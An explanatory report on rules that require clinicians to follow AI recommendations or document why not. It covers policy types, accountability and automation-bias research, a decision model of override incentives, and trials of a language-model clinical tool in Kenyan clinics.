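# Requiring clinicians to follow AI recommendations or document why not: effects on patients, workload, records and trust

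## What does it mean to require compliance unless a reason is documented?

A clinical algorithm is any software that turns patient data into a recommendation, whether by fixed rules, a predictive model or a language model. Clinical decision support delivers these recommendations to clinicians as they work, usually inside the electronic health record when a doctor orders a test or writes a prescription. Clinicians often disagree with a recommendation and override it, meaning they act against it. Hospitals, insurers and governments that install these systems must decide how easy overriding should be. Some choose an override-justification rule, which requires clinicians to follow the recommendation or record a reason for departing from it. This is stricter than letting clinicians freely ignore the advice but less strict than using software that blocks overrides.

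### One order under six policies

Suppose a 45-year-old man has had low back pain for three weeks. He has no leg weakness, fever or history of cancer, and nobody is considering surgery. His doctor orders a lower-spine MRI anyway, because this is his third visit and he says the pain is unlike any he has had before. *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests* (Kara, Turgut and Kızılay, 2026) turned American College of Radiology guidance into an explicit rule for such orders. The rule supports a scan if there is a warning sign such as suspected cancer, infection or muscle weakness, if symptoms have lasted more than six weeks despite at least six weeks of treatment, or if the doctor is considering an operation or similar procedure. The man meets none of these conditions, so the rule advises against the scan.

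When use is voluntary, a doctor may ignore the AI's advice or never open the tool. If the doctor orders an MRI against the advice, the chart shows only the order. Unless the software keeps its own log, a colleague or auditor couldn't tell that the doctor had disagreed with the AI.

A consultation mandate requires the doctor to run the order through the algorithm but leaves the decision to the doctor. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, set up such a scheme for advanced imaging. The tool showed the clinician whether the order adhered to the criteria, did not adhere, or had no applicable criteria, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The result went on the payment claim as a two-letter code beside the scan, and CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2020) explains how hospitals were to add the ordering clinician's identification number.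 The man's scan would have carried the code MF, which Atlantic Medical Imaging's *Modifier Codes* lists for orders that do not adhere. The scanning department, its billing staff and Medicare could all see that code, but nobody asked the doctor for a reason. Emergencies were exempt, and CMS imposed no payment penalties during the 2020 test period. The scheme is no longer in effect, and Find-A-Code's *ME The order for this service adheres to appropriate use criteria* gives 31 December 2024 as the deletion date of the code for adherent orders.

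A soft stop is an alert that the doctor can dismiss without anyone else's approval. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, note that it usually requires only an acknowledgement before the user can go on. Some systems also prompt for a reason. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, found that the software may offer a coded list of reasons, a free-text box or both. They expect the main readers of these reasons to be the developers and researchers who maintain the alerts, and a patient's next doctor would learn very little from a click on "not applicable".

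The override-justification rule requires clinicians to give a reason before overriding a recommendation. Researchers have tried a version of it, called accountable justification, on antibiotic prescribing for coughs, colds and other acute respiratory infections. The trial protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes how it works. When a doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis for which guidelines advise against one, an alert summarises the guideline. To prescribe anyway, the doctor ticks a box and types a reason in their own words. The alert includes a notice that other clinicians will be able to see this text in the patient's record. If the doctor leaves the field empty, the software inserts "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." The doctor can therefore still prescribe without explaining, but other clinicians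 will be able to see that no reason was given. In the back-pain case, the chart would hold a sentence about a third visit and a new kind of pain, which the radiologist, the next doctor and perhaps a lawyer could read.

When a third party must approve an order, the doctor no longer makes the final decision. In interviews for *Factors Influencing Primary Care Providers' Unneeded Lumbar Spine MRI Orders*, some primary care clinicians said they had to document six weeks of treatment, fill in an appropriateness template or telephone the radiology department before a scan could go ahead. "The MRI cannot be done unless you call the radiologist," one of them explained. The clinicians who described this stricter review also followed the guidelines more closely, though interviews cannot establish that the review was the cause. The record must then include the reviewer's decision as well as the doctor's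 request.

A full block gives the doctor no way to override the software. The doctor can drop the order, send the patient elsewhere, or change the data until the order passes. The last option is gaming, which means entering inaccurate data or reasons so that the software allows an action or counts it as compliant. Here, falsely recording six weeks of failed physiotherapy might get the order through. A block can also leave the least record of the disagreement, because colleagues have nothing to read about a blocked order unless the doctor writes a note unprompted.

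Both of these last policies are usually called hard stops. Feldman and colleagues use the term in that sense, for an alert that prevents the action or allows it only after a step such as a call to an expert. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, however, a hard stop is any alert to which the prescriber must respond before moving on, which could include a compulsory reason box. A report that hard stops work or do harm is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing which kind the hospital installed.

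This list ranks the policies by how hard it is to go against the advice. Ranking them by workload would give a different result, because a consultation mandate requires consultation for every order it covers, including those the algorithm supports, whereas the antibiotic prompt appears only when an order conflicts with a guideline.

### Seeing, answering and obeying

A memo telling staff they "must use" an algorithm could mean they have to see its advice, respond to it, or follow it. The six policies combine these duties in different ways.

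| Policy | Must the clinician see the advice? | Must the clinician answer it? | Must the clinician obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use | No | No | No |
| Consultation mandate | Yes | No | No |
| Soft stop | Yes | A click, sometimes a reason | No |
| Override-justification rule | Yes | A recorded reason, if disagreeing | No |
| Third-party approval | Yes | Yes, to another person | Unless that person agrees |
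| Full block | Yes | No answer makes a difference | Yes |

On paper, the override-justification rule never requires clinicians to follow the AI. In practice, their freedom to decline depends on how hard it is to give an acceptable reason. If the system accepts any entry, the rule amounts to a soft stop. If a department head reviews every reason and sends back the weak ones, the rule comes close to third-party approval.

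Measurement can also blur the difference between a wrong decision and an undocumented one. *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* treats an inappropriate prescription and one without an appropriate documented reason as "functionally the same" from the standpoint of a programme to curb antibiotic use. That is sensible for someone who has only the records, where the two look alike. But it means that a doctor who prescribes correctly without recording a reason scores worse than one who prescribes wrongly but documents it well.

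### Reasons in one direction or both

The rule requires clinicians to give a reason for disagreeing with the AI but not for agreeing. In the pilot trial of the antibiotic prompt, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a doctor who cancelled the prescription did not have to justify it, and no default line appeared in the chart. Agreeing therefore takes less effort, which is a reasonable aim if the algorithm is usually right. The pilot also switched the alerts off for patients with conditions such as heart failure or cirrhosis, to whom the guidelines did not apply. But the rule still makes agreeing easier in exceptions that nobody foresaw, where agreeing is the wrong choice.

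Kara and colleagues' figures give some idea of how often that might happen. They reviewed 147 consecutive lumbar MRI requests at a hospital in Antalya, Türkiye, and classed 97 as inappropriate using a rule based on the American College of Radiology's guidance. All the patients had been scanned anyway, and 15 of those 97 scans were followed by surgery or another procedure. Under an asymmetric rule, clinicians would have had to give a reason for all 97 requests but for none of the 50 that the guidance supported, although 16 of those 50 scans were not followed by a procedure.

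There is not enough evidence to call the 15 scans appropriate overrides, meaning overrides that independent reviewers, or the patient's later course, show to have been right. A procedure after a scan does not prove that the patient needed the procedure. Kara and colleagues also point out that a scan may support a decision to carry on without a procedure, so a scan with no procedure after it was not necessarily wasted.

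Under a symmetric rule, clinicians must document a reason whether they follow a recommendation or override it. The doctor who cancelled the man's scan would have to write, for example, that the man has no warning signs and should return in three weeks if he is no better. If the man turns out to have a tumour, a later reader can check that reason. The amount of extra writing depends on the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians override. If they override 30 recommendations in 100, symmetry raises the number of notes from 30 to 100. If they override 90, the top of the range Boxwala and colleagues report, it adds only ten.

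American medical regulators take a position between the two. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) is guidance for the boards that license and discipline doctors. It advises a physician who follows an AI recommendation to "be prepared to provide a rationale", and warns that following one without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document the rationale and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. Both physicians need a reason, but the guidance explicitly tells only the one who disagrees to write it down. The distinction is less clear a few lines later, where the guidance calls for documentation of how the physician used the tool's result in any case. The wording may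 change, since the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has set up a workgroup to draft new recommendations or model guidelines on AI.

### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

The New Mexico Medical Board (2024) observes that AI can be as simple as a spam filter or as complex as a black box that recommends cancer treatment, and says that all of it may support a clinician's judgement but must not replace it. That single principle may be enough for a licensing policy, but interpreting the evidence requires distinguishing between kinds of algorithm, because the kind affects what objections a doctor can raise. Kara and colleagues applied all three kinds to the same patients.

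Their guideline rules are fixed, so the same patient data always give the same answer. A doctor can see which condition failed and dispute it, for instance by noting that the man had physiotherapy at another clinic. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and the choice affects the result. The version based on British guidance classed 106 of the 147 requests as inappropriate, compared with 97 for the American College of Radiology's.

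A predictive model learns from past patients how much weight to give each item of data, and returns a probability. Kara and colleagues fitted one to predict which scans would lead to a procedure. Its area under the curve was 0.86, which means that it would give a randomly chosen patient who went on to a procedure a higher probability than one who did not about 86 per cent of the time. Someone must still decide what probability counts as advice against scanning, and a doctor who disagrees has only a number to dispute rather than a single condition. Some models also go on learning after a hospital installs them, and *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a set of proposed positions from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), warns that their performance can then drift. A doctor's documented reason for disagreeing may therefore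 no longer apply once the model has changed.

The language models were commercial versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Each was given a patient's details and returned a verdict of appropriate or inappropriate, with no explanation. Their verdicts differed for 16 of the 147 patients. Kara and colleagues also ran each model three times with the same prompt and data. All three verdicts matched for 89.1 per cent of patients with Claude and 88.4 per cent with ChatGPT, so for roughly one patient in nine, whether the doctor owed an explanation would have depended on the run.

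No clinician saw any of these verdicts before ordering, so the study is evidence about the algorithms, not about how doctors respond to them. Evidence about doctors' responses comes mostly from fixed rules, such as the alert in the antibiotic trials, which restated a published guideline. A doctor who overrode it had to argue in front of colleagues against something the profession had already agreed on, and that embarrassment may account for much of the effect. A predictive model's score doesn't have that agreement behind it, and its errors are harder to spot. The Federation of State Medical Boards still expects a physician to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how a black-box tool reached its output, which is hard for someone who cannot inspect the tool. A language model can supply an explanation on request, but a fluent explanation may persuade a doctor whether or not the verdict is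 right. Results from rule-based alerts are therefore only a starting point for assessing the newer systems.

### Better decisions or defensive paperwork

Supporters of the rule expect it to improve decisions. Having to write down a reason, or knowing that a colleague may read it, may make a doctor notice that they don't have one. Emergency doctors have suggested a similar requirement for scans that look for blood clots in the lungs. In *Use of Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography in Emergency Departments*, a literature review, one clinician proposed that the ordering system should block a scan until the doctor enters a risk score, in the hope that the doctor would reconsider.

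The rival hypothesis is that clinicians will document defensively, writing in the record to protect themselves from blame rather than to inform care. Doctors may already order scans defensively. *ESR EuroSafe Imaging and its role in promoting radiation protection* describes imaging that doctors request partly for their own protection. The same review of lung scans cites a 2012 survey in which fear of missing a clot was a motive for over 55 per cent of scans and fear of being sued was the reason for 5 per cent, though doctors may be reluctant to admit this. Under a justification rule, such doctors must weigh blame for missing a tumour against blame for defying the software, and it is not obvious which will matter more to them.

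Both hypotheses can be true of the same hospital at the same time. Suppose the prompt appears on 100 doubtful scan orders, and 20 doctors reconsider and cancel while the other 80 type "clinical judgement" and proceed. The hospital does a fifth fewer of these scans, but its charts gain 80 notes that help nobody. Both hypotheses can even be true of one doctor, who might make a better decision for a defensive reason by cancelling an unnecessary scan only to avoid writing an awkward sentence.

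Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that pressure to approve AI output quickly can reduce a physician's supervision to a rubber stamp, and a rule that requires extra work only for disagreement adds to that pressure. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. After many irrelevant alerts, clinicians pay less attention and dismiss useful ones along with the rest. Making dismissal more laborious may get a tired doctor to read the alert, but it may equally teach the doctor to enter whatever short phrase closes it.

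What counts as success also depends on the measure. A process outcome records what clinicians did, such as the number of scans they ordered. A patient outcome records what happened to patients, such as death, complications or treatment failure. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* credits accountable justification with a seven-point fall in inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in the larger of two trials, which is a process outcome. Kara and colleagues also used a process outcome, since surgery after a scan is something that doctors did. In the back-pain case, a cancelled MRI would count as a success on a process measure from the day of the visit, but if the man did have a tumour, it would not show up in patient outcomes until much later.

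## How could a justification rule improve decisions, and how could it make them worse?

A rule requiring doctors to justify overriding the software improves decisions when it prevents mistaken overrides and makes them worse when it prevents correct ones. For example, if the rule leads a doctor to cancel a back-pain patient's MRI, the patient benefits only if he didn't need the scan. The rule's overall effect depends on how many overrides of each kind it prevents, and on how much harm comes from wrongly overriding the software compared with wrongly following it.

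The rule could make a doctor reconsider an order, or drop one that would be awkward to defend to colleagues. Trying to write a reason may also send the doctor back to test the man's legs, and if they are weak, the scan goes ahead for a good reason. The written reasons may help later patients too. If many doctors write that the patient had physiotherapy at another clinic, the hospital can learn that its software is missing outside records and fix the problem.

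But embarrassment can also stop doctors from overriding the AI when they are right, especially if their reason is hard to express. Experienced doctors sometimes sense that a patient is ill before they can say why. The rule also makes complying safer for the doctor. Doctors who follow the advice and miss a tumour can blame the software, but if they override it and find nothing, there is a signed note showing that they disagreed with it. And if doctors type stock phrases to get their orders through, their notes will mislead a hospital that uses them to improve its software.

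### Counting the overrides that the rule prevents

A little arithmetic shows how these effects combine. Suppose that under voluntary use clinicians make W wrong overrides and R right ones in a year. The rule deters a share dW of the wrong ones and a share dR of the right ones. Each wrong override does an amount of harm hW, and each case of wrongly following the machine does an amount hR. Then:

Net benefit = dW·W·hW − dR·R·hR − the cost of clinicians' time

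The first term is the harm the rule prevents, and the second is the harm it causes. In an invented example, a hospital has 200 overrides a year, 120 wrong and 80 right, and each wrong override does one unit of harm. The table leaves out the time the rule takes.

| Invented case | Wrong overrides deterred | Right overrides deterred | Harm from each wrongly followed recommendation | Net benefit | Overrides that remain |
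|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each deterred, equal harms | 60 | 40 | 1 | Gain of 20 | 100 |
| Half of each deterred, wrongly following does double harm | 60 | 40 | 2 | Loss of 20 | 100 |
| Double harm, but only a fifth of right overrides deterred | 60 | 16 | 2 | Gain of 28 | 124 |

Overrides halve in both of the top two cases, although one is a gain and the other a loss. The case with the best result has the smallest fall in overrides. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a fall in its override rate alone whether a rule has helped anyone. It must also find out which overrides disappeared and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

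The formula also gives a break-even point. Ignoring time, the rule reduces harm overall if dW divided by dR is greater than R·hR divided by W·hW. In the invented hospital, if wrongly following the AI does twice as much harm as wrongly overriding it, that threshold is 160 divided by 120, or about 1.33, so the rule has to be at least a third more effective at deterring wrong overrides than right ones. If the clinicians were usually right to override, with 160 right overrides and 40 wrong, the rule would have to be four times as effective even with equal harms. Reviewers can estimate W and R by grading real overrides. The shares deterred, dW and dR, are harder to estimate because the log doesn't record overrides that never happened, so the hospital needs a comparison group without the rule.

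The time spent writing notes can also affect whether the rule is worthwhile. In the first case, clinicians still write 100 notes a year, so the gain of 20 units disappears if the time spent on each note is equivalent to losing a fifth of a unit.

The rule ought to produce what researchers call appropriate reliance on AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define this as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. They distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and appropriate reliance from compliance. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well, but is not telling good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance is also hard to bring about. By their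 count, seven studies found that an intervention improved it, five found that an intervention made it worse, and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices, so the review is a weak guide to what experienced doctors would do.

The terms used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on photographs and written specifications, closely fit the model. W is the number of detrimental overrides, where a person rejects correct advice, and R is the number of corrective overrides, where a person rejects incorrect advice. A rule that deters a detrimental override produces correct adherence, but if it deters a corrective override, the result is detrimental adherence, and a patient gets the wrong treatment that the AI recommended. The experiment could sort decisions this way because it scored each one against experts' answers, which a doctor seldom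 has during a visit.

The model counts only clinicians who would have overridden the advice. This is a large gap, because it leaves out those who would have accepted a wrong recommendation anyway. If the rule requires an explanation only for overrides, these clinicians have nothing to write and so no new reason to check the recommendation.

### When having to explain oneself improves judgment

The standard review of psychological research on accountability is by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999). According to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, its main finding was that in most situations accountability helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to an unknown audience. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability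 to help, he said, people must also respect the audience, not know its views, and not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

These conditions apply because people have easier ways to cope with an audience than thinking harder. In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested a theory that predicts three responses. People who have not yet committed to a position shift towards the audience's view if they know it. If they don't know it, they think more flexibly and criticise their own reasoning before anyone else can. People who are already committed to a position focus on defending it.

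The antibiotic prompt does not fit the favourable conditions well. The alert summarises the guideline, so the doctor can largely predict what colleagues who read the reason will think. The doctor has also already entered the order when the prompt appears, and may have told the patient to expect a prescription. The theory therefore predicts that some doctors will conform and others will defend their decision, with little rethinking in either group. Repetition might help a bit, because a doctor who expects the prompt can think about the reason before deciding, but that doctor will also have learned which reasons are accepted.

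If the guideline is right about nearly all colds, a doctor who follows it out of embarrassment will usually give the right treatment. But embarrassment doesn't help the doctor tell a wrong override from a right one, so it may deter both at similar rates. That helps patients only if the wrong overrides would do more harm in total than the right ones would prevent. A predictive model's score might prompt more thought than a guideline does, because the doctor can't be sure what colleagues would make of it. Or the doctor may assume that colleagues would agree with the software. The older experiments can't show which is true.

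The rule is a form of process accountability, because it makes doctors answer for their reasoning rather than their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the laboratory evidence, which at first sight favours the rule. Compared with people accountable for results, people accountable for their methods were less inclined to keep backing a failing choice, judged probabilities better and searched for information more thoroughly. Doctors might also find it fairer to be judged on their reasoning, since a good decision can still end badly.

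Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits extend to real organisations. Most of the experiments deliberately hid the evaluators' preferred methods from participants, whereas real employers usually have known standards. Employees can then adopt whatever method looks acceptable, even a poor one, and excuse bad results by saying that they followed procedure. Some laboratory findings also show the opposite effect. In one experiment that they cite, pressure to justify procedures led people to use narrower strategies. In another, answering for results hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required weighing a whole pattern at once. Checking whether back pain has lasted six weeks is the first kind of task, and deciding that a patient looks seriously ill is closer to the second. If that finding applies to medicine, requiring written reasons will work worst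 for the judgments that a checklist misses.

### Experiments with automated aids

Another group of experiments tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, which is easy to produce in a laboratory. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students carry out a simulated flying task, some of them with a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, and the students knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none. The aid also failed to report six other events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students working without it.

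In that study, the aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, despite its users' bias. Users also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82 per cent of the time. Over-reliance therefore need not come from too much trust, since these users followed bad advice even though they underrated the aid.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. According to Wilkins, participants held accountable followed bad directives less often and missed fewer events. Shah and Bliss (2017) found something similar in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. They gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat, which was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable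 aid made more errors, but only among those not held accountable.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found, however, that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Doctors are more like pilots than like students, because doctors and pilots already answer for their mistakes, so another demand for an explanation may add little.

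Most of the experiments had an authority figure present, whereas the reader of a medical record is usually a colleague who sees the note later. Wilkins tried to remove the authority figure in a simulation that 40 people played with an automated partner. He told half of them that someone would interview them afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both sides' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. The comparison is also a little unfair, because people who think nobody is collecting data may not try very hard.

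A bigger problem with using any of these experiments as evidence for the rule is that participants were accountable for how well they did the task, so they had as much reason to catch the machine's mistakes as to accept its good advice. An override-justification rule makes clinicians answer only for disagreeing, which may well increase automation bias even if accountability for the whole decision reduces it. The experiments also used simple simulated aids that participants could check against accurate gauges, whereas a doctor has no such gauge for checking a predictive model's score.

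### When the advice changes what the doctor wants

A doctor might also follow the software while believing it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A recommendation normally helps by giving the doctor information. In their model it also becomes a default, and a mistake is worse for the doctor if it went against the advice. It could be worse because it might lead to an audit or a lawsuit. Another possible reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, if the doctor measures losses against what following the advice would have brought.

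The prospect of blame for overriding the software could lead a doctor to skip a worthwhile scan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor counts a needless scan as one unit of harm and a missed serious disease as nine. The doctor should then scan when the chance of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The software advises against a scan, but after taking that advice into account, the doctor still puts this patient's chance of disease at 15 per cent, so the scan should go ahead. Now suppose that a needless scan brings the doctor one extra unit of blame if the software advised against it. The threshold rises to (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 9 + 1), or about 18 per cent, and the patient goes home without a scan, even though the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease hasn't changed.

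McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for a given set of recommendations, raising this extra penalty makes people follow the advice at least as often and never improves their decisions on average. In some settings, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. Decisions get worse when doctors stop acting on what they know and the software doesn't. The effect is largest in uncertain cases, because a doctor who is sure of the answer doesn't fear making a mistake and overrides as before.

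Having to write a reason is slightly different, because it takes the same work whether or not the override turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess model this in an extension that adds a fixed burden to any departure from the recommendation. If writing the note is a burden of one unit, the threshold in the example rises to (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 9), or 20 per cent. With a fixed burden, even a doctor who is certain the advice is wrong may follow it.

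How easily that happens depends on what the software recommends. When it advises against a scan, the burden of writing a note would have to reach nine units to stop a doctor who is certain of serious disease from ordering one. When it advises a scan that the doctor thinks pointless, a burden of one unit is enough to make the doctor order it for any patient with the slightest chance of disease. The same requirement therefore puts far more pressure on doctors who want to do less than the software recommends. Fear of blame may add to that pressure, since McLaughlin and Spiess expect a doctor to face less trouble for an unnecessary test than for a missed diagnosis.

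The argument that the rule must do harm relies on the main model's assumption that the doctor estimates risks correctly and weighs the harms as the hospital does. Such a doctor overrides only when overriding is better, so deterring those overrides always does more harm than good. Real doctors may be rushed, mistaken or keen to please a patient. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that if the doctor and the designer weigh the harms differently, extra pressure to follow the advice may improve decisions. Prescribing antibiotics for colds is a plausible example, because the doctor gets a satisfied patient while resistant infections harm other people. The argument for the rule is therefore strongest where doctors override out of habit or convenience, and weakest where they know something about the patient that the software doesn't.

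They suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when its output is least certain. This withholds information from clinicians but also removes the penalty for disagreeing, which can matter more in borderline cases. A predictive model can do this by withholding scores near the threshold. A fixed rule usually has no measure of uncertainty, so somebody would have to identify the uncertain cases by hand.

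This is a theory, not a study of clinicians, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite evidence that fits it. Alex Albright found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. In other experiments, people followed advice more when they saw it before forming their own view. That could be a reason to ask doctors for their opinion before showing them the AI's recommendation, but it doesn't show how much having to write a justification adds to the pressure to agree.

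### Experiments on rejecting AI advice

The obvious test would give people both correct and incorrect AI advice and require some of them to explain only their rejections. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, but two recent ones come close.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned students to different ways of handling eight AI suggestions about their writing. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion and briefly say why, while another 65 accepted or rejected suggestions without giving reasons. Because the first group had to explain both acceptances and rejections, the study can test whether writing reasons makes people more selective, but not whether requiring reasons only for rejections pushes them to agree.

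In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Some had to enter the correct value when they flagged an error, so disagreeing with the AI took more work than agreeing, as it would under the rule. But looking up a number is much simpler than defending a judgment to colleagues, and a figure in a table is either right or wrong, while a clinical judgment may not be.

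Advice from a language model often has several parts, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it can be partly correct. If a model proposes a treatment plan with five parts and the doctor changes one dose, it isn't clear whether the doctor has overridden one recommendation, accepted four, or done both. The hospital would have to settle that before it could count W and R or decide which changes need a reason. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also warn that organisations can encourage over-reliance by treating AI as authoritative, and a rule that requires reasons only for disagreement could easily give the impression that it is.

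## What happens when clinicians are free to ignore the advice?

A justification rule is worth having only if it does better than advice that clinicians can ignore. Some of the best evidence on such optional advice comes from Kenya, where Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics, built AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi.

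### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most patients in these clinics see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the electronic record with AI Consult and 51 to use it without. As an officer filled in the record, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, read the entries and returned advice marked green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns. The officer could accept, change or disregard the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it.

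The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which officers had the tool.

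Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not, so the raw odds of failure were about 8 per cent higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23 per cent lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which represents equal odds, so the trial did not show a difference either way.

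The most likely reason for the change of direction is that the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups of officers saw their patients in different places. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 trial patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the group that saw more of its patients there will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

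| Invented clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic but still looks worse overall. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the Kenyan trial, though it depends on the statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not 14 separate confirmations, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

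The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Process outcomes were more encouraging, with reviewers of 2,000 records giving higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. Individual officers also describe problems the tool helped them catch, which averages would not show. One said in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that she would otherwise have sent home an infant with a heart murmur. A specialist then diagnosed the infant with a heart defect. But the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic prescribing for feverish patients, where habit is strong.

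### How officers responded to red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4 per cent of cases, mostly so in another 42.4 per cent, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians found only 28.4 per cent of the officers' decisions justified.

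That last figure covers decisions to follow the advice as well as decisions to reject it, so it is not the share of overrides that were appropriate. Officers departed from the advice at least partly in 805 cases and followed it fully in 195, and the physicians found 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 departures, or 65 per cent, were too. The real share is probably higher, because following sound advice in full is seldom a mistake.

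These totals are much less informative about the 232 outright rejections, because most departures were partial. The physicians also had to rely largely on what the officers had written. An officer may know, but not record, that the pharmacy has run out of a drug or that the patient cannot pay for a test. Requiring officers to justify departures might have led them to record some of those reasons.

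Agweyu and colleagues describe the colours as a guide to officers' attention and mention no duty to respond. But in the tool's earlier rollout, clinicians had to view and acknowledge red alerts in a pop-up before continuing, though they could ignore yellow alerts, which were behind a bell icon (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Agweyu and colleagues call the earlier tool almost identical to theirs. If the trial kept the pop-up, its red alerts were soft stops without a reason box, so clinicians had to view the advice but did not have to follow it or explain why not. In that case, the trial compared a soft stop with no tool, and it cannot show what requiring reasons would have added.

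### Coaching without a mandate

With Penda's first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted feedback. They did so in about 60 per cent of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct advice. Penda therefore made the second version run automatically.

Korom and colleagues studied that version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. About half the clinicians saw the alerts. For the rest, the model ran without showing alerts, so Penda knew which ones they would have received. Physicians who did not know which group a record came from rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, they found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. As in the later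 trial, patients' outcomes hardly differed. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 per cent in the group with the tool and 4.3 per cent in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

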